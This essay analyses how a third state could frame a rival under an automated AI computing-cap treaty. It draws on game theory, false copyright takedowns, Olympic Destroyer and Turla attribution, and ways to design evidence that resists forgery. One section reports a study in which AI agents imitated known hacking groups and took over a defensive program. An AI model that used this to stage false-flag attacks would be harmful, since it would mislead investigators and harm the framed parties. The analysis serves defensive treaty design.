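The attackers in the model of Baliga and colleagues want to avoid blame, but none of them, including the mimic, gains when the defender punishes somebody else. The model therefore describes a thief using a false name better than it describes Ardia. Baliga did describe the missing motive in an interview for Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018). He said that somebody who wanted a war between the United States and China would have every reason to stage a hack that looked Chinese.

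The motive is easy to add to the attack condition. Let b be what Ardia gains if the enforcer punishes Belmar, measured against what Ardia would lose from its own punishment. Ardia then attacks when

x + b·(rise in Belmar's chance of punishment) > rise in Ardia's chance of punishment

Suppose that, apart from any effect on punishment, planting false records lowers Ardia's payoff by 0.05, so x = −0.05. The records raise Belmar's chance of punishment by 0.40 and Ardia's by 0.10. If b is zero, Ardia has no reason to plant them. If b is 1, the left side is 0.35, which exceeds the 0.10 on the right, so Ardia plants them. Ardia breaks even at b = 0.375.

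The extra term makes several of the model's recommendations less safe. Unlike a thief, a framer needs the enforcer to notice the incident. Sensors that detect more incidents without identifying the culprit any better could therefore help Ardia. A harsher penalty gives Belmar more reason to comply, but it probably also raises b. Committing to punish after strong evidence has a similar problem, because a framer will try to fake that evidence. The code found only in North Korean attacks would be much weaker evidence once somebody else could copy it.

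Unlike a thief, who looks only for the most convincing culprit, a framer also considers how much it would gain from each rival's punishment. Suppose Ardia could raise Corvan's chance of punishment by 0.6 and Belmar's by only 0.3, but would gain 40 from Corvan's punishment and 100 from Belmar's. Its gross expected gain is 0.6 × 40 = 24 from framing Corvan and 0.3 × 100 = 30 from framing Belmar, so it chooses Belmar, although Corvan is easier to frame. To predict framing, a designer should therefore look first at which states compete with each other and then at whose violations would be easy to fake.

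The proofs of Baliga and colleagues do not cover this case because they assume that each attacker cares only about its own punishment. They therefore do not establish that the extended game has a single equilibrium, that the four characteristics still predict who is imitated, or that commitment still reduces attacks. The direction of some effects is also unclear. More framing of Belmar would make a thoughtful enforcer trust the evidence against Belmar less, which would discourage Ardia. But if the framing also drove Belmar to cheat more often, that evidence would become more believable again.

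According to Kellogg Insight, one policy implication is that someone trying to start a conflict could exploit a promise of overwhelming retaliation after any sign of an attack, especially when distrust is already high. This follows naturally from the added term, but it is an argument about incentives, not a result proved in the published model.

### What framing does to an honest state

Framing also reduces what Belmar gains by keeping to the treaty. Suppose Belmar faces a 0.90 chance of punishment if it exceeds the cap and a 0.05 chance if it complies, so cheating raises its risk by 0.85. If framing increases the chance of punishment when it complies to 0.25, cheating raises its risk by only 0.65, even though the sensors catch as many real violations as before.

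If Belmar would lose 200 from a chip ban, its expected loss from cheating falls from 170 to 130, so a secret data centre worth 150 to Belmar becomes worth building. Deterrence falls because Belmar expects to be framed, so a fear of framing would have the same effect even if no framer existed. If Belmar never suspected the framing, its decision would not change, though the framing would still hurt it.

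The figure of 0.65 assumes that forged records do not increase a guilty Belmar's risk of punishment. If framing works independently of ordinary monitoring, it will also lead to Belmar's conviction for some real violations that the sensors miss. The chance of punishment for cheating then rises from 0.90 to about 0.92, and the difference rises from 0.65 to 0.67. The loss of deterrence is slightly smaller but still substantial.

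Better detection cannot fully offset the risk of wrongful punishment. Even if the sensors caught every violation, the difference between a violator's probability of punishment and a compliant state's would be only 0.75 as long as the compliant state faced a 0.25 risk. Raising the penalty from 200 to about 262 would restore the original deterrent of 170, but it would also increase a compliant Belmar's expected loss from 50 to 65 and would probably make framing more attractive. Reducing wrongful punishment has neither side effect.

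The draft by Welburn and colleagues helps here because it assigns separate losses to wrongful and deserved punishment. If compensation returned half of Belmar's loss from a mistaken ban, that loss would fall from 200 to 100. Cheating would then add 0.90 × 200 − 0.25 × 100 = 155 to Belmar's expected loss, enough to deter the secret data centre again. This works only if the treaty body can later tell wrongful punishment from deserved punishment.

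Their model also has an equilibrium in which the attacker always attacks and the defender always retaliates. It exists if the attacker would rather attack and be punished than be punished while innocent. A chip ban that hurt Belmar equally whether it was guilty or innocent would meet that condition, because a guilty Belmar would at least have had the extra computing. A rule tied to evidence avoids this outcome as long as compliance makes punishment much less likely. If Belmar came to believe the ban was inevitable, it would gain nothing by complying.

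Framing raises a compliant Belmar's expected loss from mistaken punishment from 10 to 50. If the treaty's other benefits are worth 40 to Belmar, it would rather leave than stay and comply. Ardia might then achieve its aim without a successful forgery, if it prefers a broken treaty to one that restricts both countries.

A human council might respond to framing by doubting the evidence. Suppose that before any records arrive, its members think there is a 10% chance that Belmar is cheating. If records incriminate only 5% of compliant states, incriminating records raise that probability to 67%. If they incriminate 25%, the probability rises to only 29%, so the council would probably hesitate. That would protect an innocent Belmar but also let a guilty one escape. An automated enforcer would keep punishing at the same rate until somebody changed the rule.

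### Provocation in the open

Framing depends on deceiving the enforcer, but a provoker may not need to deceive anyone. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) studies two leaders who each choose an aggressive or a peaceful action without knowing how willing the other is to fight. Before they choose, a third party, which the paper calls an extremist, can make a public statement but do nothing else. Everyone knows the extremist's aims, and the extremist knows how willing its own country's leader is to fight.

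Whether a hawkish extremist can cause a conflict depends on how each leader responds to aggression. If expecting aggression makes a leader more aggressive, both may turn hawkish out of fear. If it makes a leader back down, provocation fails, and only an extremist who wants peace can influence the outcome. One of the paper's examples of provocation is the December 2001 attack on India's parliament by militants backed by Pakistan's intelligence agency. India mobilised, and Pakistan moved troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one.

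In this equilibrium, the hawkish extremist speaks up only when its own leader would otherwise choose peace but is nervous enough to change course. If the extremist stays silent, the other leader therefore infers that the extremist's leader is not one of these nervous ones, and becomes more likely to act aggressively. The extremist makes conflict more likely whether or not it speaks, and both leaders would be better off without it.

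Belmar and Corvan could face the same problem under a computing cap. Each might prefer to comply if the other does and to build secretly if the other is building. Ardia could publicly announce that a race has begun, and fear of each other might lead both to break the cap. An automated enforcer would then punish two real violations. Identifying Ardia would not help, since everyone would already know who made the announcement.

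Enforcement could also prevent this outcome. Suppose Belmar loses 2 by exceeding the cap if Corvan complies, but gains 2 if Corvan exceeds it too. If Belmar thinks there is a 30% chance that Corvan will cheat, cheating is worth −0.8 to Belmar and it complies. If Ardia's announcement raises that chance to 70%, cheating is worth +0.8. An expected penalty of 1 would reduce that to −0.2, so Belmar would still comply. A reliable penalty can therefore keep Belmar compliant even when it thinks Corvan will probably cheat, provided that Belmar expects to avoid the penalty by complying.

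## Evidence from automatic penalties and promised interventions

No state has run an automated treaty enforcer, so the calculations so far have used invented numbers. But websites, online marketplaces and blockchains impose automatic penalties under fixed rules, and some record how often people abuse those rules. The best evidence about provocation comes from civil wars in which rebels had reason to hope that outsiders would intervene if the government committed atrocities.

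### Copyright notices

The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 protects a website from liability for its users' copyright infringement if the site promptly removes material that a copyright holder reports. The sender of a notice must swear to certain statements but does not have to prove infringement in court. In practice, triggering a removal takes little more than a correctly completed notice, because a site that ignores one risks losing its protection and so has a reason to act even when it has doubts.

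YouTube removes a video when it receives a copyright takedown notice, and gives the uploader a strike unless they contest the notice. After three strikes, it normally closes the account. YouTube's *Complaint for Violation of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* (2019) accused Christopher Brady of using this system for extortion. According to the complaint, in January 2019 he sent false notices against two people who made Minecraft videos. He demanded $150 by PayPal or $75 in bitcoin from one, and $300 or $200 from the other, and threatened further strikes if they did not pay. YouTube restored the videos only after the victims publicised the demands.

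The case never went to trial. Brady apologised, admitted sending dozens of false notices and agreed to pay $25,000, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group (EFF (2019)). In YouTube's *Stipulation for Entry of Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2019), he also accepted a permanent ban on sending YouTube false notices or hiding his identity from Google's services.

Brady wanted to be paid for calling off the punishment, a way to profit that the earlier formula leaves out. In the baseline example, Belmar loses 95 on average from forged records with the near-certain enforcer and 20 with the hesitant one. It should be willing to pay Ardia up to those amounts to withdraw the accusation, so a more reliable enforcer also makes extortion more profitable. This only works if the accuser can withdraw the accusation, as Brady could.

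The complaint also describes a risk in answering a false charge. An uploader who contests a notice must provide a name, address and telephone number, which YouTube forwards to the accuser. In the summer of 2019, Brady sent four notices against a third user, who contested them. Within a week, that user reported that a fake emergency call had sent armed police to his home. YouTube believed Brady had sent the notices to get the address and had then made the call, but the settlement left this unproven. A treaty could have the same weakness if Belmar had to open secret sites to clear itself. Ardia might then make a false accusation to get the sites inspected, even if it expected Belmar to be cleared.

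Rivals have also used copyright notices directly against each other. In its *Complaint* (2023), Google accused two men of sending false notices against more than 117,000 web pages, mainly those of competing shops. Google believed the men were in Vietnam and connected with websites selling printed T-shirts. It removed many of the pages from its search results. According to Google, one advertiser lost over $5 million in revenue during the 2022 holiday season before its pages were restored, and Google itself lost between $2 million and $3 million. The men never appeared in court, so there was no trial to test these claims. In *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted a default judgment and permanently barred the men from sending false notices or opening Google accounts.

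### How much abuse YouTube finds

YouTube publishes the outcomes of removal requests made through each of its tools. The table covers July to December 2023. Anyone can use the public webform, but YouTube limits access to the other two tools in the table.

| Tool | Rejected as abusive | Rejected as invalid | Content removed | Removals that uploaders contested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public webform | 6.17% | 6.48% | 86.30% | 7.5% |
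| Copyright Match Tool | 0.96% | 4.04% | 94.93% | 1.8% |
| Enterprise Webform | 0.00% | 1.34% | 98.60% | 1.5% |

YouTube calls a request abusive when its reviewers think someone probably made a false ownership claim on purpose. An invalid request is usually a mistake, such as a trademark complaint filed as a copyright complaint.

Abuse of YouTube's copyright webform has persisted for years, even though YouTube closes tens of thousands of accounts a year for trying to abuse its copyright tools. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals*, which covered YouTube's first such report, gave a webform abuse rate of 8.6%. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* put the 2025 rate above 6%. Uploaders contested 9.9% of that year's webform removals, or slightly more than 267,000. These figures imply about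 2.7 million removals and at least 160,000 requests that reviewers rejected as abusive.

These figures count only the attempts that failed, because a false notice that fooled the reviewers appears in the table as a removal. Contested removals give only a rough idea of what the reviewers missed. In the second half of 2023, YouTube forwarded 21.4% of counter-notices to the accuser and rejected most of the others as incomplete or badly explained. If it forwarded the same share of counter-notices to webform removals, about 1.6% of those removals led to a counter-notice that YouTube accepted. Some of the uploaders who filed these may have been wrong about the law, and other uploaders who had done nothing wrong may have been too frightened to file one.

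The figures also do not show how much of the abuse comes from rivals. YouTube lists competitors as a common type of abuser, alongside impersonators and people trying to remove criticism, but does not give a separate rate for each.

The difference between the tools is more informative, because the abuse rate on the webform is more than ten times the rate across the other tools. Vetting probably keeps out some dishonest people, and those who pass have valuable access to lose. However, companies with large catalogues may have less reason to lie, and reviewers may examine requests from strangers more closely. Treaty members would be few and known to each other, like the vetted companies, but they would have much stronger motives to harm a rival than a film studio has to remove a stranger's video.

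YouTube restricts its most automated tool even more tightly. Content ID compares uploaded videos with reference files from copyright holders and makes a claim when it finds a match, usually without human involvement. In 2025, only 4,454 copyright holders used it, but they accounted for 99.48% of all copyright actions on the site. A single bad reference file can affect thousands of videos. In one case, a news channel submitted public-domain footage of a Mars rover, and the system made claims against others who had used the footage, including NASA, which had filmed it. When YouTube removes a faulty reference file, it releases every claim based on that file, so the affected channels do not have to dispute each claim.

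In 2025, uploaders disputed 0.51% of Content ID claims and won about 67% of those disputes. The low dispute rate may mean that the claims are usually correct, or that people rarely bother to object. In over 90% of cases the copyright holder leaves the video up and takes the advertising revenue, and many uploaders may not think that revenue is worth disputing. A successful dispute does not prove that the claim was false, because an uploader also wins if the claimant fails to respond within 30 days. If US prosecutors are right, vetting has failed on a large scale at least once. In 2021 they charged two men with taking millions of dollars in advertising revenue by pretending to represent copyright holders.

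AI has made accusations easier to produce. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026) says that in the second half of 2025 the company, which runs WordPress.com, processed 838 unusable notices from a single monitoring firm, Enforcity. Many were generated by AI and aimed at material that did not exist on Automattic's sites. The company suspects that such firms earn money for each report they file, valid or not, so this is not evidence of framing by rivals. But the false notices still took staff time away from legitimate complaints, and Ardia could exploit that by flooding a treaty's inspectors with weak reports before submitting a good forgery.

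The DMCA allows victims to sue people who knowingly send false notices, but few have succeeded. EFF explains that a victim must prove how much the notice cost them, whereas a copyright holder can claim damages that the law sets in advance. The law firm Proskauer adds that a lawsuit rarely makes financial sense once the material is back online, and that the website usually has little reason to sue either. Both e and L in the formula are therefore small for most framers.

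### Online marketplaces

Sellers on Amazon can lose a listing or their whole account after complaints about counterfeits, intellectual property or fake reviews. Amazon's Brand Registry programme helps brand owners remove counterfeit goods. In March 2023, according to Proskauer, Amazon filed three lawsuits accusing sellers of using the programme to send false copyright notices against competitors' listings. In one of these cases, Amazon's *Complaint for Damages and Equitable Relief* is against the holders of a Brand Registry account called SIDESK.

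Brand Registry was already more selective than a public form, because a brand needs a trademark to join. In October 2025, Amazon sued a US lawyer and several Chinese companies over thousands of allegedly fraudulent trademark registrations and takedown notices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Accuses Attorney, Chinese Trademark Companies of Fraud* (2025). Amazon claims that many of the defendants' invalid trademarks were used to gain improper access to Brand Registry, and that some were then used to support false complaints against other sellers. If this is true, the framers got past Amazon's check by deceiving the government trademark office it relied on. A treaty that accepts reports only from accredited laboratories would similarly depend on whoever accredits them.

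Sellers can also frame rivals for breaking rules meant to keep the marketplace honest. Longreads reports that after Amazon cracked down on fake five-star reviews, sellers began to use them against each other. A flood of suspicious praise can make an honest seller look like a cheat. Because of such false-flag operations, a rule cannot safely treat apparent benefit as proof of guilt.

Other reports are anecdotal. A seller in Britain, quoted by PPC Land, said that a competitor had used coordinated buyer accounts, refund requests and counterfeit complaints to get his business shut down in under three weeks. Nobody seems to have verified his claim. Amazon reports that it has pursued more than 32,000 "bad actors" through lawsuits and criminal referrals since 2020, but that total covers all of its counterfeit unit's work and is not a count of framing cases. The evidence from marketplaces therefore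 shows that rivals exploit automatic penalties, but not how often they succeed.

Automatic network blocking has a similar weakness, because an attacker can fake an innocent party's address and get that party blocked.

### Confiscated deposits on blockchains

Proof-of-stake blockchains can confiscate part of a validator's deposit by rule, a penalty called slashing. Ethereum does this when a validator signs two contradictory messages, such as votes for two incompatible versions of the record. Anyone who finds both messages can submit them. The software then checks the signatures, slashes the deposit and expels the validator.

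A rival cannot forge this evidence without the validator's secret key, so it does not matter who submits it or why. Most known slashings seem to have been accidents, often because an operator ran the same key on two machines. That is reassuring about framing, but it also shows that unforgeable evidence of a violation does not establish intent. Slashing has another advantage over a computing cap because the offence itself consists of signed messages, whereas a state that builds a secret data centre does not sign a record of it.

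Missing messages are harder to judge. If a validator's vote never appears in the blockchain's record, the software cannot determine whether the validator was offline or the other validators ignored its vote. Ethereum therefore normally imposes only a small penalty for a missing vote. It also reduces the rewards of the validators whose votes did appear, in proportion to how many votes are missing.

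The griefing factor, which is the victims' loss for each unit the attackers lose, explains the second measure. Suppose 60 of 100 equal validators ignore the votes of the other 40, and each validator whose vote is missing loses 1. The victims lose 40 in total. If the attackers lose nothing, the griefing factor is infinite. If the rule also takes 0.4 from each of the 60 attackers, they lose 24 and the factor falls to about 1.7. The drawback is that the 60 validators would also lose 24 if the other 40 had gone offline without any attack.

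A low griefing factor also does not stop an attacker who expects to profit later. In the discouragement attack that Buterin described, driving out the other validators could nearly double the attacker's income. Ardia might likewise accept a loss during an investigation if it expected to lead the AI race afterwards. The blockchain case is useful for designing penalties, but it does not show how often framing occurs.

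### How far these systems resemble a treaty

YouTube can measure abuse because it receives millions of requests a year. It can compare its tools, notice a new pattern within weeks and correct its rules. A treaty might face one serious attempt in a decade, so it would have no such record to learn from. It could also tolerate far fewer failures. Catching 90% of false notices would be respectable for a website. If a treaty's review were equally good, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeded over the treaty's lifetime would be 65%.

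On the other hand, most abuse of a public form comes from people who can try it with little effort or money. Forging a treaty's monitoring records would take much more of both, so we can't use the 6% abuse rate to estimate how often states would attempt it. The few that did try would probably be far more capable than the average sender of a false notice.

The companies can also reverse their penalties by restoring a page or an account. Google restored every page of the advertiser it described, but by then the shop had lost much of its best season. Lifting a chip ban would likewise come too late for Belmar if Ardia had already overtaken it.

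Finally, companies and their users are subject to courts. YouTube traced at least fifteen online identities to Brady and could sue him where he lived. Google's defendants, however, were abroad and ignored the lawsuit. Google's case is closer to a dispute between states, where the framer may refuse to cooperate and no police force can compel it.

### Intervention as an incentive to provoke

Promised intervention in civil wars involves states, and attempts to trigger it are few and very destructive. The political scientist Alan Kuperman argued in *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* (2008) that promising intervention can cause the violence it is meant to prevent. Moral hazard is a term from insurance, where people may take more risks because somebody else will cover the loss.

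Kuperman argues that rebellion becomes more attractive to a weak group if it believes outsiders will intervene against a government that massacres civilians. Without that prospect, the group would normally not rebel, because the government would crush it. The rebels attack, the government retaliates against civilians, and outside help arrives too late for many of them or not at all. In the terms used here, the rebels are the provoker, the government is the target and the intervening states are the enforcer. The atrocities are real, and the government remains responsible for them.

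His main examples are Bosnia and Kosovo. In Kosovo, then a Serbian province with a large Albanian majority, most Albanians resisted peacefully for much of the 1990s. The Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA) then stepped up attacks on Serbian police and officials, and Serbian forces responded by attacking Albanian villages. NATO threatened to intervene and began bombing in March 1999. During the bombing campaign, Serbian forces killed thousands of Albanians and expelled hundreds of thousands. Serbia withdrew its forces in June. Kuperman relied partly on interviews with Albanian leaders, some of whom acknowledged that they had expected retaliation against civilians and hoped it would bring NATO in.

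This is better evidence of motive than historians usually have, but leaders speaking after a victory may exaggerate how well they planned it. The timing also has other explanations. The 1995 peace settlement for Bosnia did nothing for Kosovo, which discredited peaceful resistance, and the collapse of order in Albania in 1997 gave the KLA access to weapons. The Bosnian settlement partly supports Kuperman, though, because it seemed to show that outsiders paid attention to violence. The rebels may have wanted intervention even if expecting it was not their main reason for fighting.

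Alex Bellamy and Paul Williams disputed the broader theory in *On the Limits of Moral Hazard* (2012). They argued that rebellions have many causes and that intervention is too rare and uncertain for rebels to rely on. They also found no sign that rebellions or mass atrocities had become more common as governments endorsed a "responsibility to protect" civilians. But a general trend cannot rule out provocation in particular cases, because other causes of war may have declined at the same time.

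Andrew Kydd and Scott Straus modeled the problem formally in *The Road to Hell?* (2013). The prospect of intervention can embolden rebels, as Kuperman argued, but it can also deter the government from committing atrocities. The overall effect depends on which effect is stronger.

An invented example shows how the decision to rebel can change. Rebels have a 5% chance of winning alone and an 80% chance if outsiders intervene. They value victory at 100 and the losses from rebelling at 25, so rebelling is worthwhile if the chance of intervention is above about 27%. At first, the government would respond to a rebellion with atrocities half the time, and outsiders would intervene in 20% of those cases. The chance of intervention is then only 10%, so the rebels don't rebel.

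Now the outsiders make a firmer promise, which raises the chance that they intervene if there are atrocities from 20% to 60%. If fear of intervention halves the government's readiness to commit atrocities, from 50% to 25%, a rebellion has only a 15% chance of leading to intervention, and the rebels still don't fight. If the government's readiness falls only to 45%, that chance rises to 27%, just enough for the rebels to fight. Atrocities then become more likely, even though the government is slightly more restrained, because there is now a war.

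Statistical studies have mostly examined what happens after outsiders intervene. Matthew Krain's *International Intervention and the Severity of Genocides and Politicides* (2005) found that military interventions directly opposing the killers made mass killings less severe. Reed Wood, Jacob Kathman and Stephen Gent found in *Armed Intervention and Civilian Victimization in Intrastate Conflicts* (2012) that when outsiders support one side, the other side tends to kill more civilians. Neither result shows whether the expectation of help causes rebellions. To test that, researchers would have to know what potential rebels believed before deciding whether to fight, including those who chose not to.

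Kosovo therefore shows that provocation in the hope of intervention is a realistic strategy, but not that it is common. The case is an imperfect guide to a computing cap, because the KLA was fighting for independence and Ardia would only be seeking an advantage. The objection that rebels cannot count on intervention applies even less well, because an automated enforcer exists so that states can count on it. In the example, if outsiders intervened after atrocities 60% of the time, rebellion would be worthwhile when the government was more than 44% likely to commit them. If outsiders always intervened, that threshold would fall to about 27%. Certain punishment would also be a stronger deterrent to the government, so the danger is greatest when the target cannot fully control its own forces or believes that its survival depends on breaking the rule.

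## Choosing evidence that a third party cannot easily fake

To frame Belmar, Ardia needs evidence that seems to come from Belmar. Two hacking cases linked to Russia show how well one actor can pass for another and how investigators find out.

### The Olympic attack of 2018

On 9 February 2018, malware known as Olympic Destroyer hit the computers of the Winter Olympics in PyeongChang, South Korea, around the time of the opening ceremony. According to Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018), it shut down display monitors, the Wi-Fi and the Games' website, and visitors could not print their tickets. Within days, research teams had attributed it to Russia, China and North Korea. CyberScoop's *Winter Olympics hack shows how advanced groups can fake attribution* adds Iran. Most of these early attributions relied on a few samples that somebody had uploaded to a shared malware database.

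The samples contained clues that pointed to different attackers. Cisco Talos, a security research group, found a file name and a way of deleting data that resembled the work of Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea. But other researchers had already published both, so anyone could have copied them. Another company found that 18.5% of the code matched a password-stealing tool used by APT3, a group usually linked to China, but that tool was based on a program anyone can download. Talos concluded that the evidence was contradictory and did not identify the attacker.

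Kaspersky, a Russian security company, had a clue that looked much stronger. Traces of the programming environment in the files completely matched earlier Lazarus software and matched no other file the company knew. Its researchers provisionally blamed Lazarus, but began to doubt this while working at an affected site in South Korea, because the motive and some of the methods did not fit. They then checked each feature by hand and found that the traces did not match the code around them, which showed that somebody had forged them. The Japan Times (2018) reported the discovery 26 to 28 days after the attack.

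Officially naming a culprit took much longer. On 25 February, SiliconANGLE's *US intelligence officials point finger at Russia over Olympic hacking* (2018) relayed a Washington Post report in which anonymous officials blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The British government first publicly blamed the GRU on 19 October 2020, 32 months after the attack. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) named the GRU's Unit 74455, with at least 95% confidence, and said the unit had posed as North Korean and Chinese hackers. The same day, American prosecutors announced charges against six officers of that unit, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020). No court has tested the charges.

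Kaspersky showed that the clue implicating North Korea was forged, but did not know who had planted it. Its tentative lead pointed to Sofacy, a different GRU unit from the one Britain later named. This is encouraging for Belmar, which only has to show that the evidence is false. In the formula for the framer's gain, that would raise d, the chance that somebody recognises the fake in time, even if e, the chance of identifying Ardia, stayed low.

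British officials thought that the attack's purpose was almost certainly sabotage, so it was probably not framing in the strict sense. The International Olympic Committee had barred Russian athletes from competing under their flag, which gave Russia a reason to attack even if nobody punished North Korea, and nobody seems to have punished it. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Russian intelligence officers charged by US for cyberattacks*, prosecutors called the attempt to blame North Korea a failed false flag. The forgery misled some private researchers for a while, but CyberScoop notes that it is unclear whether it would have fooled any intelligence agency.

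An automated enforcer that relied on Kaspersky's fingerprint would have fared worse. Suppose a fingerprint appears in 90% of attacks by Lazarus and, by coincidence, in one in 10,000 attacks by anyone else. If Lazarus carries out a tenth of all attacks, a match makes it 99.9% likely that Lazarus is responsible. If other attackers start copying the fingerprint in 5% of their attacks, the probability falls to 67%. Tests on old files would not reveal the problem, because nobody had forged the fingerprint in them.

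### Russian hackers with Iranian tools

The second case lasted longer. Turla is an intelligence-gathering hacking group that many researchers associate with Russia. In late 2017 and early 2018, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published two warnings about Turla's use of tools called Neuron and Nautilus. The security company Symantec publicly connected the tools to APT34, an Iranian group, in June 2019, more than a year after the warnings, according to Dark Reading's *Russian Hackers Using Iranian APT's Infrastructure in Widespread Attacks*. That October, NSA and NCSC (2019) reported that the tools were very likely Iranian. Turla had acquired them without the Iranians' cooperation and, almost certainly, without their knowledge.

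The confusion could have led investigators to blame either country for the other's spying. An investigator who traced an intrusion to the Iranian servers that Turla had taken over would have blamed Iran, while one who had read the early warnings and treated Neuron as a sign of Turla could have blamed Russia. NSA and NCSC say Turla wanted access to more victims, and they do not suggest it was trying to get Iran punished.

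Investigators told the two groups apart by comparing records from many victims. In some cases, someone using an internet address associated with Iranian hackers had installed a tool that Turla's servers later connected to. Turla had also scanned more than 3,500 internet addresses for Iranian back doors. A partner of the Iranians would presumably have known where the back doors were, so the search suggested that Turla was working alone. One victim's records would not have revealed this pattern, and investigators enforcing a treaty could miss similar patterns if they examine each alleged violation separately.

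The case also shows that a correctly encrypted command does not prove who sent it. The Iranian tools accepted only commands prepared with the right cryptographic keys, but Turla had those keys too. It had broken into the Iranians' systems and copied files, passwords and a record of what their operators typed.

### Does AI make imitation easier?

In June 2026, Balassone and colleagues described AI agents that imitated five known hacking groups. There were 20 experiments, one for each combination of group, simulated network and defending AI model. For the ten successful attacks, the table shows how many of the observed techniques appear in the imitated group's public profile.

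| Group imitated | Usually linked to | Techniques observed | Share in the group's profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT29 | Russia | 41 | 80% |
| APT28 | Russia | 45 | 71% |
| APT41 | China | 42 | 64% |
| APT44 | Russia | 42 | 60% |
| Lazarus | North Korea | 38 | 55% |

Balassone and colleagues conclude that somebody could plausibly mistake the agents for the real groups. But they did not ask any analysts to identify the attackers, so the study does not show that the agents would have fooled anyone. They also do not report how well each set of techniques matched the other four profiles. Without that comparison, a 71% match with APT28 could mean that the agents resembled APT28 in particular, or that they used techniques common to many profiles.

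Some of the results suggest the second explanation. The agents started with the same techniques in all 20 experiments, whichever group they were imitating. In eight of the ten successful attacks they also took over the same defensive program, though none of the profiles told them to. Balassone and colleagues say a defender could not tell the groups apart because the behaviour was too generic. Some differences appeared later in an attack, but the agents did not get that far on the better protected military network.

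Generic behaviour makes Ardia harder to identify, which lowers e, but it does not make Belmar look guilty. A framer needs the enforcer to blame a particular rival, and the study provides much less evidence that AI can make that happen.

The study is also small. The researchers tried each combination once, always with Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacking model. Claude Opus 4.6 also drafted the reports, although a person checked them against the logs. Alias Robotics, the researchers' main employer, built one of the defending models and the agents' software, so it benefits if people believe its agents are capable. A preliminary check with independently developed software produced matches in the same range for two of the five groups.

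AI may also help investigators. Rani, Saha and Shukla (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Advanced Persistent Threat Attribution*, argue that automated attribution is faster than manual work, handles more data and reduces human error and bias. Their main case study is the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers hid malicious code in updates to widely used business software. After its discovery in December 2020, several security companies compared the code, the servers behind it, and the hackers' behaviour and choice of victims, and attributed the attack to APT29. The case is a good example of several kinds of evidence agreeing, but human experts did most of the analysis.

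Balassone and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mezzi and others in which language models gave inconsistent and overconfident answers about who was responsible for attacks. Newer models may do better, but a system trained on past attacks learns which clues go with which group, and an imitator copies those same clues. AI might be more useful for checking whether evidence is internally consistent, as Kaspersky's researchers did by hand, than for identifying the attacker.

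### Evidence that only the accused could produce

A treaty's designers can avoid some of these problems by choosing in advance which evidence will count. No one has tried the choices below in a treaty that caps computing, so the case for them rests mostly on reasoning and invented numbers.

The clues that pointed to Lazarus were weak partly because they were public. A better trigger rule would require evidence that only Belmar's equipment could have produced. For example, each monitored chip or power meter could sign its readings with a secret key stored inside it. Anyone can check such a signature, but producing one requires the key. If Ardia plants an unsigned record in the treaty's database, the system can reject it automatically. Ethereum's slashing rule, described earlier, protects honest validators in the same way.

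However, a signature shows only which key signed a reading. The reading is still wrong if somebody has tampered with the meter, and as the Turla case shows, a spy can steal keys without the owner noticing. Designers can limit the damage by giving each device its own key that never leaves the device. A thief with one key could then fake readings from only one machine. Ardia would need many keys to make Belmar appear to exceed a national cap, and inspectors could check some of the machines in person.

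A more serious limitation is that only registered equipment produces signed records. In the original example, Ardia invented a Belmari data centre. Accepting only signed records would have defeated that fraud, but it would also miss a real secret data centre, because Belmar would not install the treaty's meters there. Signed records can show that a declared site is exceeding its limit, but finding undeclared sites requires indirect evidence such as electricity use, chip sales and satellite images, some of which is easier to fake.

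The rule could therefore trigger the chip ban on signed records from a declared site, with some independent confirmation. Indirect evidence of an undeclared site could trigger an inspection instead, and the ban would follow only if the inspectors found computers there. Ardia would find it harder to put a data centre in an empty field than to plant a record of one. Inspections would slow enforcement, which the next section considers.

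### Channels that do not share a source

A rule can also require two channels of evidence to agree. Suppose Ardia has a 0.8 probability of faking each channel. If the channels are independent, its probability of faking both is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If both draw on one source, Ardia only has to fake that source, and the probability is still 0.8.

The same requirement makes real violations harder to prove. If each channel detects a violation with probability 0.9, two independent channels both detect it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The table compares this with other rules.

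| What must show a violation | A forgery passes | A real violation triggers the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Two channels fed by one source | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Two independent channels | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Three independent channels | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| Any two of three independent channels | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The two-out-of-three rule in the last row gives less protection than it may seem to, because Ardia can usually fake each channel in this example and so will usually fake at least two. A majority rule helps against forgery only if each channel is more likely than not to resist it. If Ardia could fake each channel with probability 0.3, it would have about a 0.22 chance of faking at least two.

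It is easy to overestimate how independent different analyses are of each other. In the Olympic case, several companies studied the software, but most of the early verdicts were based on the same few samples. Even if all the companies had blamed North Korea, their agreement would have been little better evidence than one company's opinion. Kaspersky's visit to South Korea was more useful because it provided information that the forger had not put in the samples.

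Ardia's planted records appeared to come from data centres, chip makers and power companies. They amount to only one channel if they all pass through a database that Ardia can alter, or if one AI model interprets them all and Ardia finds a way to mislead it. A designer can look for such weaknesses by following each reading from the physical measurement to the final decision and listing every person, company or program that could change it on the way. Any that appear on more than one list are shared sources.

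If there is an even chance that the two channels in the example depend on the same database, Ardia succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.72. The second channel then gives only half the protection the designer expected.

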